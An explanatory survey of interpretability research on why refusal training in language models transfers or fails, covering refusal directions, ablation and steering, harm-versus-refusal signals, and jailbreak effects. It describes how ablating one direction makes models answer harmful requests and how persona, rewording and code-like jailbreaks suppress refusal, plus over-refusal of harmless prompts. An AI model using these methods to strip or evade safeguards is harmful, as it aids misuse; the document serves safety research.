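# Internal mechanisms that determine when safety behavior transfers

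## What is being measured inside a model when safety transfers or fails?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before companies release these models as assistants, they train them to refuse requests for harmful help, such as with weapons or fraud, but no training set can include every way of asking. *Safety transfer* occurs when a model also refuses harmful requests that differ in kind from those it was trained on, such as requests in another language or an unusual format. A difference between the training inputs and the inputs the model later receives is called a *distribution shift*, and refusals transfer across only some of these shifts.

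The failures can be large. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three models 572 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into 13 other languages. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Failures can also occur within one language. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at different levels of bluntness without changing their aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect.

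A compliance rate shows how often a model answers harmful requests, but not why. When Llama answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may not have processed the sentence well enough to identify what was being asked. It may have identified the request but not detected that it was harmful, or detected the harm and answered anyway. These failures look the same in the output but need different fixes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, try to distinguish them by measuring and altering the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

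### Where researchers take the measurements

For every token of its input, a model holds a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. After L layers the vector at a given token is therefore a running sum:

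x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here x_0 is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. (The equation leaves out some rescaling steps.) This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one token is an *activation*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream as a shared channel between components. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it.

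The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Chat models wrap each request in a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the same few tokens always sit between the request and the response. Attention runs backwards over the whole input, so the activations at these tokens can still carry information about what the user asked. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and researchers often follow it by measuring harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the template tokens. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calls the activation just before the response the model's "decision state".

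The simplest tool for reading an activation is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and assigns one label if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. If researchers train the probe on activations from harmful and harmless requests, the sum serves as a harm score for any new request.

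*Sparse autoencoders* give a more detailed reading. Such a network learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …

Nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. Each entry in the dictionary is a *feature*, and many features respond to something a person can name. To find features that go with refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues counted how often each one was active on prompts that call for refusal and on benign prompts, then ranked the features by the difference. Rewriting an activation in terms of features loses some information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a published dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of the same model, and the rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals (1 means exactly the same direction). An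 experiment on features therefore acts on most of the activation but misses the rest.

### Finding a direction, removing it and adding it

Much of the research on refusal rests on three short formulas. The first compares two averages, taken at the same layer and token position:

d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This is the *difference-in-means direction*. Dividing d by its own length gives a vector r of length one. *Ablation* removes whatever part of an activation x lies along r:

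x′ = x − (x · r) r

The dot product x · r (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures how far x extends along r. *Steering* adds a multiple of r instead, with a number α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αr

Suppose activations had only two entries, and harmful requests averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to length one gives r = (1, 0). If a harmful request has activation (3.5, 2), its dot product with r is 3.5, so ablation subtracts (3.5, 0) and leaves (0, 2). Steering with α = 3 adds (3, 0) to the activation, so a harmless request at (1, 2) moves to (4, 2), and its first entry now matches the harmful average.

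Ablation set the first entry to 0, although a typical harmless request has a 1 there. So ablating a direction can produce an activation that no ordinary request would produce, instead of making the request look harmless. Ablation also left the second entry unchanged. If the model kept some information about harm there too, in a form that averaged out across the two training sets, the difference in means would not reveal it.

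The opposite problem is that the subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two sets. Harmful requests in these experiments are also requests that the model refuses, and they may be blunter or use more alarming words than the harmless ones. Before averaging, Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model did not tend to refuse, to make sure that the activations were related to refusal. This is sensible, but it ties harm and refusal together even more tightly in the contrast. A direction's name therefore refers to the two sets of prompts used to compute it, and papers that use the term "refusal direction" may have used different sets.

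### The result that started this line of work

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these formulas to 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, which produced a large pool of candidate directions. They then tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that best removed and induced refusals without otherwise disturbing the model much.

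With the chosen direction ablated, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction had the reverse effect on 100 harmless instructions, leading models to refuse requests such as one for the health benefits of yoga. After ablation, the models kept most of their other abilities on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, though their accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This matters because a model might also stop refusing if its general competence had collapsed.

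Adding the direction at a single layer was enough to induce refusal, while Arditi and colleagues removed it at all layers and token positions. This difference may be because the stream is a running sum. A vector added once stays in the stream for all later layers, but if it is removed at only one layer, a later layer can add it back.

A single direction had a surprising amount of control over refusal in every model tested. Before 2024, one might reasonably have guessed that refusal consisted of many separate learned responses to different sorts of bad request. Most later work either builds on the single-direction finding or qualifies it. Joad and colleagues, for instance, found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of multilingual safety, cites work describing "concept cones" of directions that can each control refusal.

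Arditi and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their findings. They used "refusal direction" as a convenient name and did not claim to know what the direction means; it might equally represent harm or danger. Their search procedure relied on rules of thumb, so it shows that such a direction exists but not that they found the best one. They had no evidence on proprietary models or on models larger than those they tested. They also examined how an adversarial suffix (text appended to a request to defeat the refusal) suppresses the direction, but only with one suffix on one model. The main experiments used inputs that the models already refused reliably, so they mostly left open why refusals disappear on some unfamiliar inputs.

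### What reading, removing and adding can each establish

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy shows that the model's activations contain the relevant information, but not that the model uses it. Activations can contain information left over from earlier computation that no later layer uses, and a probe may have learned something that merely correlates with harm in its training data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) limits the justified conclusion to the claim that some direction in the activation predicts the concept. Barez and colleagues recommend, among other checks, training the same kind of probe on random labels, because success on the real labels means little if the probe also does well on random ones.

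Tiwari and colleagues measured the difference between what a probe reads and what a model uses, studying truthfulness rather than refusal. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They ranked the sparse autoencoder features by how closely each one aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on up to 27%. Sets of the same sizes flipped about 6% when the features ranked high only for the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading almost five times as much as ablating the shared features did.

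This result is partly built in, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The overlap of 12 in 100 is also far above the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, choosing features by the probe's weights alone would have picked mostly the wrong ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes can recover and what affects the answer, in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions between images changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those positions. In the final layer, the activations there revealed the count clearly, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

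Ablation gives more direct evidence of what the model uses. If removing the direction r stops refusals, the model depended on something along r for those requests, or on something else that the removal damaged. To test whether damage explains the result, researchers remove random directions for comparison and check that the output stays coherent.

If refusals continue, the result is harder to interpret. If later layers in the two-entry example refuse whenever either entry is large, zeroing the first entry would not stop the model from refusing a request that makes both large, even though the model uses that entry. Joad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B still refused many requests after they ablated a direction drawn from safety refusals, and they suggested that redundant paths had survived. But when Wang and colleagues ablated directions from the same model, compliance with harmful requests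 approached or exceeded 90% in the languages where it normally refuses. The two teams used different prompts, and Wang and colleagues searched across layers for the most effective direction, while Joad and colleagues took theirs from a fixed middle layer. The surviving refusals might reflect a backup mechanism in Llama or a less well-chosen direction. It is hard to tell which without running both directions through the same test.

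Steering shows that pushing activations along r is enough to change behavior. This is good evidence that r has a causal influence, but rather weak evidence about how the model normally works. With α = 10, the harmless request at (1, 2) in the example moves to (11, 2), far outside anything the model produces without steering. Later layers may handle such an input very differently from a real harmful request. Barez and colleagues also warn that a push can act on several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

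Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives an argument for small pushes, where the change in the model's output is roughly Jv. Here v is the steering vector and J is a matrix describing how the output responds to the activation. If a nonzero vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, and steering with v + u works just as well as steering with v. Whenever such a u exists, infinitely many steering vectors work equally well, and behavior alone cannot show which of them the model uses.

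Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, but not refusal. Vectors from two different extraction methods had nearly the same effect on the output despite pointing in quite different directions. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54). That result is less convincing than it looks, because getting the same outcome from two roughly opposed vectors could also mean that neither had much effect. The algebra does not depend on the sentiment result.

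The most important restriction for safety transfer is that each of these results has been shown only for the inputs tested. A direction that controls refusal of plainly worded English requests may not control refusal of encoded ones, and checking this requires repeating the intervention on encoded requests.

### Four steps for sorting the findings

It helps to ask of any finding, and of any failure, which part of the job it concerns. To refuse a harmful request for the right reason, a model has to do roughly four things:

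1. Decode the content, getting from the surface form (a language, an encoding, an oblique phrase) to what the user is asking for.
2. Recognize harm in that content.
3. Trigger refusal, so that recognition turns into a tendency to decline.
4. Write and sustain the refusal, producing the words and not drifting into compliance some sentences later.

These steps are a way of sorting evidence. Establishing them as a circuit would require identifying the components behind each step and showing how they connect. Real models may well not keep the steps separate or in order. The residual stream keeps early information available, so a model could refuse in response to an alarming word without working out what is being requested. Its safety behavior would then look good only when the word was present. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found could belong to the second step, the third, or both,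 because their harmful prompts were also the ones the model refused.

Researchers can measure some of these steps better than others. They usually measure harm at the end of the request and refusal in the template. The fourth step gets less attention, partly because many studies use a *refusal score*, which compares the probability that the response opens with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", with the probability of any other opening. This score takes little compute, but it ignores everything after the first token. *HARC* (2026), a training method that couples the harm and refusal directions, works at positions in both the prompt and the response, so it does cover the fourth step.

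Readings at several points in a model can help locate a failure. For example, a model might answer a harmful request in Yoruba. If the harm reading is as high as for the English version but the refusal reading is low, the fault probably lies between recognition and refusal. If both are low, the trouble seems to start earlier, and researchers can check whether refusal returns when steering makes up the missing amount. However, a low harm reading could also mean that the model represents harm in Yoruba along a different direction, which the researchers' direction misses because it came from particular prompts, usually English ones. In the two-entry example, this would be a request at (1, 4), which looks perfectly harmless along r. One way to separate the two explanations is to train a new probe on Yoruba requests and see whether it detects harm that the English direction missed. Researchers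 would then also have to intervene along the new direction, because the probe might have found something that the model never uses.

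## Does a model represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

Comparing a harm reading with a refusal reading can locate a failure only if the two measure different things, and they may not. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found could track harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They started by observing that the models refused harmful requests much less often when they deleted the template tokens that follow the request. A model has read the whole request by the request's last token, so something that matters for refusal seems to happen in the few fixed tokens after it.

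### The requests that models get wrong

The requests fall into four groups, depending on whether they are harmful and whether the model refuses them. When the model responds correctly, it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so these cases can't show whether an activation tracks harm or refusal. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, where it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. None of the requests contained a jailbreak (wording designed to defeat refusals).

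Zhao and colleagues used the correctly handled groups as reference points and measured which one each mistake resembled. One version of their score for an activation h is:

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A high score means the activation looks more like those from harmful requests that the model refused. If activations at a given token track harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answered should score high, and harmless requests that it refused should score low. If they track whether the model refuses, the scores should be reversed.

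Both patterns appeared, but at different tokens. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still looked like other harmful requests. At the last template token, just before the response, the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model answers. The team also checked the other template tokens and a few tokens before them, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all the models only at the last token of the request.

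Zhao and colleagues pointed out another possible explanation for the second pattern. Activations just before the response might still track harmfulness but wrongly represent some harmful requests as harmless, which would explain why the model answers them. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering to test it.

### Reply inversion

Researchers computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. In their slides, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions for Llama 2. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering could not distinguish them. The harm direction might cause refusal by making the request look harmful to the model, while the refusal direction might cause it directly.

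*Reply inversion* makes these two effects call for opposite words. The prompt states what a user wants to do, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes harm now has to use the agreeing word, while "No", the word closer to a refusal, means that the request is harmless. The slides show the test in both directions:

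| Request in the question | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

If the harm direction merely promoted refusing words, adding it would have left the answer about the cake at "No". The refusal direction does leave that answer at "No", but this is weaker evidence, because a direction with no effect would do the same. The harmful row provides stronger evidence, because there the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which means "harmless". A direction that made requests seem more harmful would have kept the answer at "Certainly".

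The harmful row also suggests that the refusal direction may be shallow. A reader of the team's post on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer, whereas a real refusal would mean declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may indeed work by making the model produce words that express refusal. Their experiment therefore separates harm from a tendency to produce such words, but it does not show whether models also have a distinct internal decision to decline.

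A later replication succeeded only in part. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test, which matched the size of the push and compared it with pushes in random directions. There, the harm direction flipped no replies and moved them slightly toward "safe".

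### Risk categories, fine-tuning and Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues also computed harm and refusal directions for separate risk categories, and found that the harm directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did. They suggested that this might help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one category can weaken its safety in others, since the training may act mostly on a refusal signal that the categories share.

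Some of the variation in the harm directions may come from subject matter. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed a harm vector for each of 11 categories and a general one from all of them. They removed each category vector's component along the general vector, then added the remainder to harmless requests in a reply inversion test on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models, the remainders for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects on judgments of harm. Several others had little or no effect, so they probably encode what a category is about more than how harmful it is.

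Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left their internal harm signal largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the signal doesn't just reflect the refusal a model is about to give. It also shows that the signal doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the fine-tuned models still have it and answer anyway.

The team turned the signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content, on harmful requests that the tested model had failed to refuse. For Qwen2 and requests that used persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. For about a quarter of those requests, then, the harm signal failed as well as the refusal. Because every request was harmful, a detector that flagged everything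 would score 100%, but Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Across all the jailbreak methods, the paper's abstract describes its performance more modestly, as "comparable to or better than" Llama Guard's.

### Could the difference come from where researchers read the directions?

Several papers from 2026 also found that models represent harm and refusal along different directions. *HARC* reports this in five model families, with the two directions close together at mid-depth and furthest apart in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* studied Sarvam-30B, a multilingual model, and found that the harm direction was nearly perpendicular at every layer to the change in activations that accompanies refusal.

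A low cosine is weak evidence of separate representations when the directions come from different tokens, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Suppose a model computed whether a request was harmful at the request's last token, then copied the result into different entries of the vector at the template tokens. The two directions would be perpendicular but carry the same information. Reblitz-Richardson found that in four models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, activations varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the token that marks the transition to the response, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the content. Directions from such different spaces would also tend to have a low cosine, whatever they represent.

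The same paper shows that the result depends heavily on which token is used. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the cosine between the harm direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token was 0.16. When both were read at the instruction token, it was 0.977. Neither number is conclusive. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the contrasts used to compute the two directions at the instruction token overlap, so they would give almost the same vector even if the model distinguished harm from refusal. Within the model's written reasoning, where the contrasts overlap less, the cosine was 0.49, which would fit two related but not identical signals.

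This objection is weaker against the clustering result. Zhao and colleagues compared activations with others at the same token, and the prompts the model handled wrongly switched clusters from one token to the next. Copying a harm judgment into new entries of the activation vector would not have caused that switch. Reply inversion doesn't depend on the angle between the two directions either, because it compares their effects.

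Park and colleagues test this more directly, because they computed every direction at the last token of the request. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%. This can't be explained by one direction being stronger overall, because each had the larger effect in one of the tests. But the test used at most 100 requests, so the refusal rates represent about one request and seven requests. Across all 11 categories, directions that raised judgments of harm more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 in the three models. Judgments of harm and refusals can therefore change separately even when every direction comes from the same token,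 but they usually rise together, as one would expect if recognizing harm normally leads to refusal.

Park and colleagues also found that two directions can be perpendicular in one layer without being independent across layers. Their remainders were perpendicular to general harm in the layer where the researchers added them, but most still increased the activation's alignment with general harm in later layers, and did so more than random perpendicular directions did.

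### What a "belief" in harm amounts to

Zhao and colleagues define a model's "belief" that a request is harmful by which cluster the activation falls into. Any feature that reliably distinguishes the two reference groups can put a request in the harmful cluster, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

One such feature could be the token where researchers take the reading. If harmful prompts in a dataset more often end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, a difference in means at the last token will partly measure punctuation. This probably has little effect on Park and colleagues' results, because they matched their harmful and harmless prompts in topic and sentence form. In all 11 example pairs they print, both prompts end in the same punctuation mark.

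Alarming vocabulary may also make harmfulness and refusal look separate. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim rested on a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction. Kwon computed both on a test set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one about killing a computer process. On that set, harm and refusal diverged mainly because the model refused harmless requests that sounded bad, so the refusal direction partly reflected the wording.

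Kwon then varied harm and wording separately, with 120 prompts in each combination, on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Prompts | Share refused | Average harm score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

Removing the alarming words from the harmful requests changed neither refusals nor the harm score, so the score does not just count such words. The two harmless rows come from different datasets, so the gap between 59% and 8% is an upper limit on the effect of wording. Refusal mostly follows harm here, and Kwon concludes that refusal isn't a separate feature. But the model refused more than half of the requests in the third row although their average harm score was low, which is the split that Zhao and colleagues described.

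Kwon took the score at the last token of the prompt, which the paper treats as the decision point. Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before the response group by whether the model refuses. These findings can both be true because clustering reflects the largest differences between activations, while a probe can find a smaller one. A harm signal may well be present alongside a stronger refusal signal.

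Kwon looked for a refusal decision distinct from harm by holding harm fixed. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts given under the same mild pressure to comply and answered the other 29. The difference in means between these groups was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (cosine 0.06), but it predicted refusals hardly any better. Its AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, was 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the harm direction and 0.5 for guessing. A full linear probe on the same activations reached about 0.85. The decision therefore seems to depend on information beyond harm, but no single direction captured it in this model. Seventy prompts are too few to determine how many directions are needed.

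Reply inversion is the best evidence that the harm signal involves more than cluster membership, because moving an activation along the harm direction changes the model's answer to a question about harm. But the separation between harmfulness and refusal may vary between models. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy at judging right from wrong fell only from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction cut that accuracy from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions left it near 75%. Moral judgment is broader than recognizing harm, but the result suggests that refusal and the evaluation of content share more mechanisms in Llama than in OLMo.

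Evidence from model weights suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, with some exceptions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified the weights behind several capabilities, including detecting harm and explaining why a request is harmful, and found little overlap between these sets of weights. But after aggressive pruning (deletion of weights) aimed at refusal, Qwen-2.5-14B explained harm poorly, in one case citing a typo as the problem with a plainly dangerous request. The pruning may have damaged something that refusal and the understanding of harm share, or the model more generally.

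### Two places where transfer can fail

If recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, an unfamiliar input might never produce the harm signal, or might produce a strong signal that later layers don't turn into a refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026), a method that lets a model skip some of its layers, provides an example of the second case. A probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946, but running or skipping a single later layer could still change the model's response to the same prompt. Another 170 pairs of refusals did not change, so running or skipping the layer did not act as a general switch for refusal.

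*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in encodings, argues that if an encoding damages the model's harm signal, the model needs more or better safety data. If the signal survives but the model fails to use it, the link between the signal and refusal needs fixing. The study tried to tell the two cases apart by applying a probe to the encoded requests, but the probe did not transfer well enough, and the study withdrew that part of the analysis.

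## Why does a model that recognizes harm sometimes comply anyway?

Models often identify something as harmful when asked about it, but help with it when the request is practical. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a study of open-weight models, measured how often a model scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying a harm and still gave guidance that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. This happened in 4% of cases about trafficking, 39% of those about labor abuses and 79% of those about surveillance.

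A model that correctly identifies harm when asked directly may not make the same judgment while it is acting. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens. When given the pages from a harmful task and asked about them, agents that reason before acting said to stop in 90–97% of cases, compared with 9–15% for matched harmless tasks. When asked just before confirming the action, agents said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the key fact about the person involved was on the current page, but in only 2–14% if they had read it several screens earlier. Some agents that seem to ignore their own judgment have therefore probably not made that judgment at the time they act. Measuring activations during the request can help distinguish them from agents that recognize the harm and comply anyway.

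### How a harm signal normally leads to refusal

Refusal may depend on only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations between 42 matched pairs of requests and measured how much the model's behavior changed. As more of the morality-related activations were swapped, the model's moral judgments changed more. The effect on refusal stopped growing at about the level of a single harm direction, and roughly three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral part. OLMo could therefore represent in detail why a request is wrong while most of that information has no effect on whether it refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on moral content more broadly.

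The harm signal also needs working components downstream to produce a refusal. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that they had linked to refusal, then greatly amplified the harm signal, but refusals did not return. A stronger signal apparently can't make up for the loss of these heads, although disabling them may also damage the model in other ways.

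*SafeDepth* tested a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some of its layers. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.3% with all 32 layers to 41.7% with skipping. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 could be identified as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to harmful answers. Ordinary models run every layer, so these cases don't show how often a complete model detects harm and answers anyway.

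Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and restoring a single later layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. Restoring all the skipped layers reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak more when done while the model read the prompt (to 9.6%) than when done only while it wrote the response (to 36.4%). Part of the larger reduction may reflect a general rise in refusals, because the model also refused 27.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 12.0%.

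The words of a refusal appear only in the later layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B and checked which word the model would produce if the activation at each layer went straight to the output. "Sorry" was never the top candidate at layer 18 of 28, but it was in 14 of the refusals at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The computation that caused the refusal may have happened well before those layers.

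### Three patterns in successful jailbreaks

Chua and colleagues, who developed *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), examined how jailbreaks interfere with the link between harm and refusal. They used four difference-in-means directions, two from before the response and two from during it:

| Direction | Where they measured it | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, before the response | Last token of the request | Harmful and harmless requests |
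| Refusal, before the response | Template token after the request | The same two sets of requests |
| Harm, during the response | Average over the first 32 response tokens | Harmful and harmless answers |
| Refusal, during the response | Average over the first 32 response tokens | Refusals and harmful answers |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two harm directions and the two refusal directions are all closely related at layer 12 of 32. By layer 27, the directions within each pair are still similar, but harm and refusal are nearly perpendicular. The separation is weaker during the response, where the cosine similarity between harm and refusal is 0.27. An activation in these later layers can therefore have a high harm reading and a low refusal reading, or the reverse.

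At layer 27, three kinds of successful jailbreak had different effects before the response began:

- **Persona framing**, which asks the model to play a character, kept the harm signal but suppressed refusal.
- **Semantic rewriting**, which recasts a request in innocuous terms, did the reverse. The harm reading fell below that of ordinary harmless requests, while the refusal signal stayed active.
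- **Code-like input** suppressed both signals, so these requests looked much like harmless ones.

The second pattern is puzzling because the model complied despite an active refusal signal, which conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The way the researchers computed that direction may explain this. Both directions measured before the response come from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so the "refusal" direction may include features of harmful requests that don't cause refusal. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with ones it answered would be a better test.

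The contrast between persona framing and rewriting is also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where both kinds of jailbreak had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal. So a diagnosis based on one model's pattern may not apply to another.

### Recognizing harm during the response

Once Llama started to answer, the harm and refusal readings for persona-framed and rewritten requests rose to match those for other harmful requests, but the readings for code-like requests rose less. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes the harm in what it is writing, but too late to change course. Kwon also found that a model can represent harm strongly while refusal fails early in the response.

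*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer, a sign that they recognize the harm. The researchers measured how likely a model was to continue its answer with a statement that the content was illegal and unethical. In Qwen2.5-7B, this measure distinguished harmful from harmless answers better while the model was writing than after the answer was complete, and it worked best just as the harmful content appeared.

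*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), by contrast, found that the signal became clearer as a harmful answer went on. The study inserted template tokens, which normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, into the response and measured the signal there. The two results may be compatible, because template tokens might reflect evidence from the whole answer, while a warning has to fit the sentence just before it.

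Harm may be easier for the model to recognize during the response because a harmful answer is usually plainer than the disguised request that produced it. Chua and colleagues took each reading at the response token where the signal peaked for that type of request, so the signal may not last throughout the answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* stopped harmful answers at arbitrary points by inserting the template tokens partway through the response. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to come too late to be useful, but models don't normally act on it at that stage.

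### Why refusal depends on the first few words

A likely explanation is that safety training mostly changes how responses begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave chat models and the pretrained models they came from the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

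The first few tokens of a response strongly affect whether the model goes on to give a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B a refusal opening to continue, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. The model could already continue a refusal before any safety training, so the training could greatly reduce harmful answers just by teaching it to start one.

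Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training data encourage this shortcut. People who write example responses rarely begin with harmful content and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to the training loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the strength of the push on that token's score is:

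push = 1 − p

At the start of a refusal, p is low and the push is strong. Once the refusal is under way, even a model without safety training is likely to continue it, so p is higher and training changes less. Lyu and colleagues prove that changes concentrate on early tokens if p later gets close to 1. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, average p settled at around 0.5, which leaves the push at half its maximum strength. The theory explains why training changes early tokens more, but it may not fully explain why later ones change so little.

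*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the weakness to position. In its account, early tokens get stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction. Position can't be the whole explanation, because different training can move the changes deeper into the response. Qi and colleagues did this by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The resulting models often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged form of preference training. Between response tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models.

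Even deeper training transfers imperfectly from one part of a response to another. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings. The model then failed to recover in 9.0% of tests where the harmful text came at the start, but in 22.3% where it came later. They argue that a model needs to learn to stop a harmful response at any point.

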